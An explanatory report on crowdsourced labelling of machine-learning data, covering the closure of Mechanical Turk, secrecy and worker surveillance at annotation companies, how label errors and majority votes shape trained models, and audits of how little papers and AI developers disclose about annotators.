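# Crowdsourced labelling of machine-learning data: what platforms hide, how task design reduces annotator error, and how reliable the labels are for safety

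## How does a labelling task reach a crowd worker?

Crowdsourced labelling means paying people, through an online service, to label data for a machine-learning system to learn from. A label may be the name of the animal in a photograph, a box around a pedestrian, a flag on an insulting comment, or a choice between two chatbot answers. A crowd worker is an annotator, or person who labels data, who takes the work task by task through an online platform. The requester is the company or researcher who posts the work and pays for it. Datasets often need more labels than a requester's own staff could supply. Amazon, which ran the best-known platform until September 2026, advertised it as an alternative to hiring a large temporary workforce.

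The requester and the annotator normally never meet. The requester has to fit everything the annotator needs to know on a web page, and learns about the annotator only through the platform.

### One job, step by step

*Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025) gives the example of software that tells dog breeds apart. A team building it might start with 10,000 photographs that have no breed labels.

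The team first writes the instructions, which contain a list of breeds, a sample picture of each, and a rule for awkward cases such as a crossbreed or a photograph with two dogs. It also builds the page where annotators see a photograph and pick a breed. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (Ramírez and colleagues, 2021) lists the choices that can change the outcome of crowdsourced work, including the instructions, the interface, which workers are eligible, the time allowed, the reward and the quality checks.

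Nobody will label 10,000 photographs in one sitting, so the team splits the job into microtasks of perhaps ten or twenty photographs each. It then has to price a task without knowing how long one takes. Requesters usually run a pilot, timing a few workers on a trial batch and setting the price to reach a target hourly rate. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023), a review of 171 research articles from 2012 to 2021, includes several such calculations. Hara and colleagues paid 75 cents a task, or about five cents a label, based on a rate of ten cents a minute, or $6 an hour. Roitero and colleagues paid $1.50 a task and aimed for at least the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Han and colleagues paid the equivalent of $13.50 an hour. At five cents a photograph, with three annotators for each, the dog job would cost $1,500 before the platform's fee.

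AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, also told requesters in its manual *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* to set one time limit for how long a worker could spend on a task and another for how long the task stayed available.

Next, the requester can restrict the task to workers from certain countries, workers with a record of approved work, or workers who pass a test. Among the projects in the pilot review, Kiesel and colleagues required at least 100 approved tasks. Swinger and colleagues added an exam after finding that the workers in their pilots didn't know the items they were given.

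Then the team posts the tasks, and workers browse them and choose which to do. The team's filter limits who can take the tasks, but the team doesn't pick individual workers. Ramírez and colleagues point out that the pool of active workers changes through the day because the platforms are global. One expert they interviewed thought that even the requester's name could make a difference, because people would be excited to work for NASA.

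After a worker submits the labelled photographs, the requester either accepts the work and pays, or rejects it. On Amazon's platform, work counted as approved if the requester left it unreviewed for 30 days, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). A rejection costs the worker the fee and damages the approval record that other requesters use as an entry requirement. To decide what to accept, many requesters mix in gold questions, items that already have a reference label (the answer the requester treats as correct). The dog team might include photographs whose breed a vet has confirmed.

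Each photograph now has three answers, which the team must combine into one. This step is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a majority vote. If two annotators chose Chihuahua and one chose Bulldog, the team records Chihuahua. Unless the team also keeps the separate answers, nobody who uses the file later can tell that photograph from one on which all three annotators agreed. Researchers measure such agreement with statistics, some of which correct for chance. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, report that large projects usually use about three annotators per item. AWS advised requesters to add workers for complex jobs and warned that extra workers might make no difference to simple ones.

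### What the label does to the model

Training can start once the file is complete. The model predicts the breed in a photograph, and the training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next prediction for a similar photograph will be closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The program can check predictions only against the labels, so if a Chihuahua is labelled Bulldog, it adjusts the model towards the wrong answer. A few scattered mistakes among thousands of labels may do little harm, but if annotators consistently label every small tan dog as a Chihuahua, the model learns to do the same. "Label noise" refers to both the share of wrong labels in a dataset and their pattern.

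A filter for harmful text works in much the same way. Annotators mark comments as harmful or harmless, the trained filter scores each new comment, and the website's operator chooses the score above which a comment is removed or sent to a moderator. But no expert can settle whether a joke is hateful. Eckman and colleagues say that image classification tasks tend to be objective, while judgments about whether content is harmful tend to be subjective. Subjective labels depend partly on who the annotators are and how the requester asks the question.

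Language models add a further step. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one; that choice is a preference label. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard formula, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

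Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the language model itself to write answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The preference labels therefore affect answers that no annotator has read. If hurried annotators tend to choose the longer answer, longer answers will score higher, and the language model will eventually learn to write them.

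Training data are safety-relevant if their labels teach a system to recognise or avoid harm, or to act where an error can injure someone. Examples include the text filter's labels, a radiologist's marks on a scan, outlines of pedestrians for a driving system, and preference labels on answers to a question about poisons. A preference between two birthday poems is not safety-relevant. Whether a label is safety-relevant depends on how it is used. A box around a dog in a street scene is safety-relevant if a car's braking system learns from it, but not if a photo album does. The annotator who draws the box may have no way to know how it will be used.

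### Who recruits, who checks and who sees whom

The dog job went through an open marketplace, where requesters post tasks to anyone who meets the entry requirements. A requester can instead buy finished labels from an annotation company, such as Scale AI, that manages its own or subcontracted annotators. More recently, networks such as Mercor have recruited professionals such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and judge material for AI developers. Eckman and colleagues say that domain experts provide high-quality labels but are expensive and scarce. The table gives the usual division of roles, though contracts vary.

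| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who checks the work | Who sees whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | Workers sign up with the platform and choose tasks; the requester sets entry requirements | The requester | The requester sees an account and its work record; the worker sees the task and the requester's account name |
| Annotation company | The company or its subcontractor | The company, before delivery; the customer may check a sample | The customer deals with the company and seldom with annotators; annotators may not learn who the customer is |
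| Network of paid experts | The network, on the strength of qualifications | The network, the customer or other experts | The network knows each expert by name; what customer and expert learn of each other depends on the project |

Crowd platforms and managed services overlap in practice. Eckman and colleagues, one of whom works at Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants and annotators, list Scale AI both as a source of crowd workers and as a managed service. Requesters can also use their own employees. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, the guide to Amazon's tool for running labelling jobs, customers could choose the Mechanical Turk crowd, an outside vendor or a private workforce.

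For jobs run through Ground Truth, AWS barred requesters from showing Mechanical Turk workers any personal or health information. It also did not support using those workers to label video frames or 3D point clouds, the sets of measured points that laser scanners on self-driving cars produce. A hospital with identifiable scans or a carmaker with laser data therefore had to use a vendor or its own staff. As a result, some of the labelling that most directly affects physical safety took place outside the open marketplace, where outsiders find it hardest to study. Researchers could post a test task on Mechanical Turk for a few dollars, but they have no equivalent way to examine the work inside an annotation company.

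### Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own shop, then opened it in late 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) pointed out that this figure came from product documentation rather than a recent count. Amazon did not disclose how many workers were still active. Kauffman (2026) gives a worker's account in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman came to the platform in 2015, when illness made it necessary to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. The tasks included surveys,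 content moderation and government work, and the pay was typically poor.

In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as an annotation tool for AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). By then many academic researchers had begun to worry about the quality of the answers, and over the years many moved to Prolific. Chatbots made the quality problem worse. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to do their tasks.

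*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) later found a starker difference between the two platforms. It used the same five-minute survey on both and admitted only US participants with approval rates above 98%. Its detection rules flagged 83.7% of the 49 people on Mechanical Turk for using a language model, against 8% of the 50 on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. The samples were small, the task was a survey rather than labelling, and a flag does not prove that a particular person used a language model. Still, the gap is far too wide to be due to chance, and it suggests that requesters could no longer learn much from a near-perfect approval record.

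Amazon closed the platform to new customers on 30 July 2026, announced in late August that it would shut the platform down, and did so on 30 September. The only reason it gave was an assessment of its "programs, tools, and services".

Two related Amazon services, Ground Truth and Augmented AI (which sends a model's output to people for review), lost access to Mechanical Turk workers but did not close, although reports differ. Amazon wrote in its closure notice that the closure "also applies" to both services, then explained that customers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers for labelling jobs or human review. Both services had stopped taking new customers on 30 July, The Decoder reported, and AWS told existing Ground Truth customers that they could carry on as normal.

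Amazon named no replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). TechRepublic and The Next Web both name Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as the firms that now compete for this work. The Next Web reports that the market has grown, and that buyers who once paid a few cents a task now pay for selected workforces and expert annotation. AI systems now do many of the simplest tasks. The move to these firms often puts a company between the requester and the annotator, where there used to be only a website.

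Research has not moved as fast. Of the 171 articles in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, 59.6% used Mechanical Turk for their pilots, and 13.5% used CrowdFlower, the next most common platform. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) covers 143 NeurIPS papers and 128 ICLR papers that used crowd workers; both are leading AI conferences. More than half of the NeurIPS papers and 65% of the ICLR papers named Mechanical Turk, and most of the rest named no platform. Neither count isolates labelling experiments, but both fit the wider pattern that most published experiments on crowd labels used a platform that no longer exists. Many of those experiments also date from before chatbots could do the tasks. An error rate from such an experiment describes that workforce at that time. A comparison within one experiment, say between clear and vague instructions for workers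 from the same pool, is more likely to hold elsewhere.

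## What do the platforms hide, and why?

Crowdsourced labelling leaves the people involved knowing little about one another. Requesters do not know who the workers are. Workers often do not know who wants the labels or what for, and they have few ways to reach others on the same job. The people who eventually use the data, or a product trained on it, usually know nothing about either group. Companies hide some of this information deliberately, while some stays unknown because nobody asks for it.

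### The requester cannot see the worker

On an open marketplace, requesters deal with pseudonymous accounts. They can set a minimum approval score (the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted), but they don't learn the worker's name, training or circumstances. On Upwork, a marketplace where businesses hire freelancers, requesters instead choose people from their profiles and portfolios.

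For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 US requesters between November 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 46 had used Mechanical Turk, and 30 had posted annotation or classification tasks. There were 38 researchers and 14 people working on commercial products. The interviewers found them through online forums and professional networks, so the counts do not represent requesters in general.

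Most interviewees had only a vague idea of who did their tasks. Many thought of the workers as the general public. One admitted to having "no idea", and another considered the workers' backgrounds unimportant. An exception was a requester who corresponded regularly with a few workers and learned that they were supplementing disability benefits. That requester came to picture many of the workers this way, but recognised that these were only the ones who wrote.

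The requesters interviewed talked about good data but never about a good worker. When answers looked wrong, they took more interest in the workers and blamed "bad actors" who cheat for the money. To keep such people out, they used entry requirements and checks as substitutes for knowing the person, which Rothschild and colleagues call proxies. The table lists the main proxies, with weaknesses that the researchers or their interviewees pointed out.

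| What the requester wants to know | Proxy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the worker know English well? | Country filter, or a "native speaker" setting | Shuts out fluent immigrants; workers can disguise their location with a VPN |
| Has the worker been reliable? | Minimum approval score (95%, 98% or 99%) and number of past tasks (50, 100 or 1,000) | Unfair rejections drag down the score |
| Is the worker making an effort? | Time taken, keystrokes, answer patterns, trick questions | A practised worker may be much faster than the requester expects |
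| Is the answer right? | Match with the majority, or with the requester's own labels | Matching the majority penalises minority views |

Approval-score thresholds vary so much that a worker with a score of 97% would meet one interviewee's threshold but not those of two others. One requester wrote trick questions so hard that workers called the requester an "evil genius". Speed checks can penalize experience, because someone who draws boxes around objects all day will probably do it faster than a requester who has drawn a few for practice, and the requester may then reject the work as careless.

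Rothschild and colleagues conclude that proxies fail two standard tests of a measurement, because requesters measure the same quality in incompatible ways and have no evidence that their measures capture it. The first criticism is convincing, but the second is too sweeping, because at least one requester they interviewed had checked a proxy against results. This requester ran a cost analysis on "Masters", the workers Amazon singled out for long and successful records, and found that their results were so much better that paying extra for them saved money. Another interviewee stopped using Masters after reading on a forum that ordinary filters would find workers just as good. These two accounts don't establish how well the Masters label worked in general.

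All these filters apply to accounts, and the person using an account can change. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training. One advertisement promised more than $1,000 a week and included a screenshot of a dashboard from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance AI trainers. A requester who filters for European accounts may therefore get labels from someone who bought one.

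### The worker cannot see the client or the purpose

Platforms hide information mainly through subcontracting and confidentiality agreements. For the article *You Could Be Next* (2026), Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, many of whom worked for the expert network Mercor. One of them, Katya, joined a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and checklists for grading a chatbot. Managers referred to the chatbot's developer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for.

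According to Dzieza, this secrecy is standard practice. Projects have codenames, and workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement let workers describe their job only in broad terms, such as improving models for "a top AI lab". Some workers were so afraid of breaking the rules that they replaced the codenames with their own in public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe".

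Hiding a task's purpose can affect the labels more than hiding the client's name. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to slowed-down recordings and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped. In many clips, a person talking to a chatbot occasionally said "huh" or "I see". Ernest assumed that the client wanted more natural conversation, but he did not know. Whether a murmured "huh" should count as a speaker's turn may depend on whether the client is a transcription company or wants a chatbot that keeps talking through small noises of agreement.

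Secrecy also denies workers the chance to refuse work they object to. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, recounts a Bureau of Investigative Journalism finding that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, an annotation company that supplied a secret unit called Big Safari. Dias spent a year mapping such platforms and found many projects with only a nickname and a short description. One, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage, and its advertisement did not name the buyer.

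The clients of some closed projects have become known. Dzieza identified Meta as the client for an Instagram video-tagging job that employed about 5,000 people through Mercor.

### Workers cannot easily see each other

Crowd workers have no shared office, and on open marketplaces they take tasks alone. Annotation companies often provide a chat room, but they control it. When Mercor ended the Instagram job, it invited the workers to a new project called Nova, which paid $16 an hour for the same work instead of $21. Mercor had also cut the chat channels to two, removing the help and support rooms, and had switched off direct messages between workers.

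According to Dias, Appen also tells workers in its terms not to discuss confidential information in groups or chats that it doesn't provide. Workers form such groups anyway, and in the ones Dias joined, people were looking for support and for instructions on how to complete tasks.

There is a reasonable case for banning annotators from sharing answers. When a requester takes a majority vote among three annotators, their agreement is useful evidence only if they answered separately. If one tells the other two what to put, the requester has paid for three labels but has only one independent judgment. This doesn't justify stopping workers from asking each other what a rule means, and it doesn't explain why a company would delete its own help room.

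### The eventual user sees none of them

A company that licenses a chatbot or buys a labelled dataset is at the end of a long supply chain. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva tried to reconstruct part of that chain for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies. Silva had no access to the contracts and used press reports, trade union statements and company publications. Silva considers the resulting list probably incomplete.

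Even so, it contains at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many such companies recruit worldwide, so the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to where its annotators live. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used to develop their models.

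Buyers can also order human labelling through the large cloud services, which recommend suppliers. Silva found that Amazon screens the suppliers in its marketplace for security and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it screens for working conditions. A customer who relies on Amazon's recommendation therefore does not learn whether the annotators had enough time or training to do the job well.

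Users of finished products know even less. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Someone who works with the conversations doubted that ChatGPT's users knew about this. OpenAI said that software removes personal information before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through.

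### Companies can still watch the work closely

A company can know a great deal about how its annotators behave even when it knows little about their expertise. At Mercor, software called Insightful tracked a former television writer's working time to the second. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to confirm that he was still working. Companies told Dzieza that they needed such software to count hours accurately and catch cheating. Requesters can also monitor workers on a smaller scale. One person Rothschild and colleagues interviewed recorded workers' keystrokes to check that they were not bots.

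On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over this kind of monitoring, under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who do tasks such as writing prompts and ranking chatbot answers. Each complaint concerns an individual worker. noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It went to four national regulators because Scale AI has no main office in the EU. If it had one, a single regulator would have been in charge.

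*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) sets out noyb's main allegations. Noyb alleges that Scale AI tracked people at work with advertising and analytics tools, including ones from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. It also alleges that the company put them through repeated biometric identity checks and left their requests for their own data unanswered. According to *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers allegedly followed workers, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the recording could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

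Scale AI told the technology news site The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate. The company said it discloses Outlier's practices to workers and requires their consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by the end of October, when Rijo reported on them.

The trade in accounts gives Scale AI a plausible reason to check identities, though it would not by itself justify repeated face scans or advertising trackers. If noyb is right about the recordings, they might also help judge labels. A replay could show that a worker hesitated over an item for a minute and changed the answer twice, signs of difficulty that a client who receives only the finished label cannot see.

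### Why keep it this way?

Cost is the most obvious reason. A requester with thousands of photographs to label can't interview every annotator, but software can accept or reject accounts by rule. Companies can also replace workers quickly if the work doesn't depend on who does it. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding and paid less as they went on, and that Mercor replaced those who couldn't keep up. These interviews show how companies benefit from treating annotators as interchangeable, but they don't prove that companies adopted pseudonyms or codenames for that purpose.

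There is better evidence that clients want to guard their plans. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google quickly said it would cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to keep its strategy, priorities and data from Meta. Silva cites reports that Google had been paying Scale AI about $150 million, around a fifth of Scale AI's revenue. Competitors can learn a lot about a developer's plans from its labelling tasks. Some Mercor workers had to write requests that made a model fail, and a competitor who saw a thousand of those requests, with the developer's name attached, would have a good idea of the model's weaknesses.

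Outsourcing also helps clients avoid responsibility for workers. Google and Meta have argued in court that they did not employ people who worked for them through intermediaries. Scale AI describes the workers on Remotasks, another of its platforms, as independent contractors who choose when and how much to work. Silva argues that large clients shape working conditions whatever the contract says, because a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone does not show that the raise was the reason.

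Workers' contractor status would limit a client's liability even if everyone knew the client's name. Codenames also make it harder for workers to complain, because they first have to find out which company to complain about. It is hard to tell how much this matters to companies, because they would use the same codenames to protect trade secrets.

Pseudonyms can also protect workers. The people on disability benefits might not want every requester to know their names. One interviewee of Rothschild and colleagues tried to infer workers' "ethnic background" from the way they wrote, to check that they came from the right region. A requester who had names and photographs could discriminate far more easily. Confidentiality agreements can protect third parties, such as the ChatGPT users whose conversations OpenAI's contractors read. These are reasons to withhold names and private conversations,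 but a platform could still tell requesters that an annotator is a nurse, or tell annotators that a driving system will learn from the boxes they draw, without exposing anyone.

The companies' replies do little to explain the secrecy. Amazon referred Silva to its supplier standards, which require safe working conditions and respectful treatment. Appen said its new pay rates guarantee everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage and that people on sensitive projects can use its wellness services. Scale AI said it had invested in improving conditions and has safeguards that keep earnings at or above local minimum wages, but it did not confirm that it works for Amazon. Appen and Meta both declined to tell Dias how they trained and paid a group of Brazilian fact-checkers.

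### How much of it comes from requesters who don't ask?

Amazon decided that requesters on Mechanical Turk would deal with accounts instead of named people, which made it hard for some requesters to select the workers they wanted. One who needed fluent English speakers never found a reliable way to check for them. Others tried workarounds; one posted tasks during British, Australian and American working hours to reach workers in those countries.

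But requesters could have learned much more than they did. They could have asked about training or experience in the task itself, written to workers, as one interviewee regularly did, or watched how a trial group handled the instructions. Only three interviewees described a formal pilot with workers to find out how long a task took. Twelve made a rough estimate, and nine timed members of their own laboratory. Eleven set the pay at a more or less arbitrary figure, such as 50 cents. These numbers cover only the interviewees who described their method, but they suggest that many requesters never looked for information about the work that the platform did not hide.

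Habit seems to explain part of this. Seventeen interviewees had learned from colleagues or collaborators how to post tasks, and seven had taught themselves. Only three had direct support from the company that ran the platform. A new requester who copies a 98% approval threshold from a colleague or a published article may never wonder what it measures.

Annotation companies leave much less to individual habit because their contracts require secrecy. A Mercor worker, for example, would have broken a contract by discussing the client with a colleague. The largest clients could lift some of the secrecy by naming their suppliers, but in 2025 three of them refused. Indifference is therefore a good explanation for much of what academic requesters didn't know on Mechanical Turk, but not for the secrecy of the commercial projects that now supply AI developers.

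### From an ambiguous case to a wrong label

Suppose a requester asks for a box around every pedestrian in a set of street photographs, and one photo shows someone pushing a bicycle. The instructions don't mention bicycles. If the worker knew the boxes would train a car's braking system, they would surely draw one. If they thought a city was counting its walkers and cyclists, they might hesitate. But the worker doesn't know the purpose, has no one to ask and could lose the fee for a wrong answer. So they guess, and the requester files the guess with the labels they were sure about.

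Each step in that story is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others. Ambiguous cases clearly occur, but whether workers have anyone to ask about them depends on the project. Nova's workers found no team leaders and no help room. On another Mercor project, Chris, the former television writer, asked for guidance and got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment." OpenAI's contractors have instruction guides and chat channels, and one guide requires them to pass along conversations that raise safety concerns. Mechanical Turk workers could write to a requester but couldn't count on a reply in time.

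Workers on a marketplace have good reason to fear rejection. A requester who rejects a task pays nothing but has already seen the labels. Some requesters have exploited this through mass rejection, turning down large amounts of legitimate work to get it free. Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, campaigned against the practice, and Rothschild and colleagues criticise Amazon for responding late. They add that some victims had to take very badly paid tasks to rebuild their scores.

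A worker's approval score can take a long time to recover from rejections. A worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections has a score of 100%. If one requester rejects 50 further tasks, the score falls to 1,000 out of 1,050, or 95.2%. The worker then needs another 1,450 approvals with no rejections to get back to 98%, or 3,950 to reach 99%. Until then, the worker can't take tasks from any requester who sets those minimums, whatever the reason for the rejections.

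Annotation companies create a similar fear by threatening dismissal. Chris said that if you use your judgment and get it wrong, "you get fired". He saw that colleagues were gone the day after they admitted in the chat that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task.

It is harder to show that fear makes workers guess. Chris responded by working unpaid, switching off the tracking software while he read instructions and whenever he went over the target time. In his case, fear seems to have led to more careful work for the client. Other workers may skip a hard item or ask about it in an unofficial group. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the Brazilian fact-checkers, who classified posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to classify 40 an hour, about 90 seconds each, on subjects that included politics and a devastating flood. Dias reports that the quality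 of the work fell and that, without adequate guidelines, workers often turned to ChatGPT for help. This is testimony from one project, and it doesn't include a count of wrong labels.

Requesters who reject answers that differ from the majority give workers a reason to guess in a particular way. The safest answer is the one that other workers are likely to choose, even if a careful reader would choose another. Imagine an item on which the obvious label is wrong, and three annotators who each have an 80% chance of choosing it. If they answer independently, a majority vote will record the wrong label with a probability of

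0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90%. In 51% of cases all three will agree on it, and the mistake will look like a certainty. The 80% is an invented figure, but the same thing happens whenever most annotators lean towards the same wrong answer: a vote makes the error more likely to end up in the data.

When requesters keep only the winning answer, they end up treating guesses as facts. An "unsure" button would at least let workers record their doubt.

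Even where every step holds, secrecy may not be the main cause of errors. The fact-checkers had confidential training materials and poor guidelines, but they were also poorly paid and had 90 seconds per post. People in a hurry make mistakes even when they know whom they work for. An experiment could separate these causes by giving annotators from one pool the same pay, time and items, telling a random half what the labels are for, and letting a random half of both the informed and uninformed groups ask the requester questions.

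## How much about the annotators is disclosed?

Suppose a news website wants to train a comment filter on someone else's dataset. To judge whether the data are good, it needs to know more than the number of comments and the list of labels. Annotators who weren't fluent in the language may have missed insults. If the instructions didn't mention sarcasm, annotators probably handled it inconsistently.

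*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language researchers publish such facts. The table lists the main facts a data user needs and the share of labelling tasks for which the researchers' papers reported each one. Some percentages come from adding up the audit's detailed counts.

| What the user needs to know | Why it matters | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
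|---|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | Crowd workers, students and the researchers themselves differ in skill and motive | 87% | 92% |
| How many annotators there were | A few people's habits can shape a whole dataset | 49% | 68% |
| How many of them labelled each item | A label may rest on one opinion | 69% | 63% |
| What they earned, or that they worked unpaid | Low piece rates reward haste | 37% | 63% |
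| Instructions complete enough to reuse | The user can check the rules for awkward cases | 20% | 40% |
| How well they knew the language | Weaker speakers may miss tone and slang | 18% | 26% |
| Whether they had training | Untrained annotators may each invent their own rules | 13% | 21% |
| Whether anyone filtered out bad work | Careless answers may still be in the file | 28% | 24% |
| How disagreements became one label | A majority vote can hide a close call | 23% | 24% |

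The audit did not cover four other things a user would want to know: how long annotators had for each item, whether they knew what the labels were for, whether anyone answered their questions, and what happened when the requester rejected their work. Any of these could affect how much an annotator guesses.

### The audit of 1,603 papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading venues in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. They used 34 search terms, such as "annotator" and "crowdsourcing", and kept 1,603 papers that described human annotation. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 2,667 labelling tasks in these papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. Separating the tasks matters because a paper may use students for one and crowd workers for another.

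To check the model, 12 researchers filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements to produce reference labels. The model matched these labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two researchers working separately had matched each other (79.2%). The researchers were not very consistent, partly because many papers describe their annotation so vaguely that careful readers disagree about what happened.

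Some of the high figures are also less reassuring than they look. The audit reports that 86.5% of tasks came with information on the annotators' expertise, but this includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Papers gave an actual level of expertise for 1,245 tasks (47%), and the model matched the reference labels less often for expertise (53%) than for any other category. The overall figure of 90.4% for recruitment is generous too, because a paper can count as disclosing recruitment if it says the annotators were "students" without saying what they studied.

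The search probably favoured papers that take annotation seriously enough to mention it in the abstract, so reporting across the whole field may be worse. A missing fact doesn't prove bad practice, because researchers may have trained their annotators carefully without reporting it. But someone deciding whether to use the data can't tell from the paper whether they did.

### Better reporting, except on disagreement

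Reporting of most details improved between the two periods, and the share of tasks with a reported exact pay rate rose from 18% to 32%. Reporting did not improve for the facts that would help most in judging an individual label. Papers became less likely to say how many annotators labelled each item, and the share that explained how disagreements became final labels barely changed.

Reported filtering may have fallen simply because researchers used crowdsourcing less. Its share of tasks dropped from 47% to 25%, and researchers filter crowd workers' answers much more often than those of students or colleagues.

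In 2022 the main NLP conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which prompts authors to consider their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested its effect by scoring each task on the share of applicable facts that were reported. Average scores had been rising since 2018, made a small jump in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The slowdown affected both papers that built datasets and papers that evaluated models, so a change in the mix of papers doesn't explain it.

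This is only weak evidence that the checklist worked, but it isn't good evidence that it failed. The comparison depends on the rapid improvement of 2018 to 2021 otherwise continuing, and four years of data are a poor basis for assuming that. NeurIPS had also introduced a similar checklist in 2021, which may already have changed researchers' habits.

Papers that created datasets reported more about their annotators than papers in which people judged a model's output. Anyone who relies on human ratings to decide whether a model is ready for release therefore tends to know less about the people behind those ratings than users of training data know about its annotators.

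In an earlier audit, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) reached a broadly similar view using a different method. They collected 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation, and graded how well the dataset creators had managed quality. They rated most as good or excellent, but 30% as subpar. Few papers mentioned training, pilot studies or labelling in rounds with corrections in between. Many calculated agreement or error rates from too few items to support a conclusion. The grades depend on what the papers reported, so a careful project that reported little about its process could have received a bad grade.

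### What do AI developers publish?

The companies that build large AI models publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Three indicators cover new data made by people: its largest sources, the developer's instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. These three belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire training data. The average score for that group was 31%, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero.

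OpenAI received no points on any of the three, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's scoring sheets. In the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's training and safety) for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI mentioned only information that its users or "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Anthropic was slightly more specific in its Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources. Neither passage gives the number of annotators, their qualifications or how often they agreed. Both companies have released newer models since.

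Google also scored zero on all three indicators. It told the index's researchers that it withheld its sources of human-made data for safety and security reasons, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

A high score doesn't mean that a reader can learn anything about the annotators. IBM earned full marks for data acquisition, including the points for instructions and labour practices. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* explains that IBM had created no new human data for the model, so there were no annotators to describe. A developer can also earn the labour point by stating that it doesn't know its annotators' conditions. Rewarding that candour is reasonable for a transparency index. However, even a complete answer to all three questions could leave out the annotators' training, expertise and rate of agreement.

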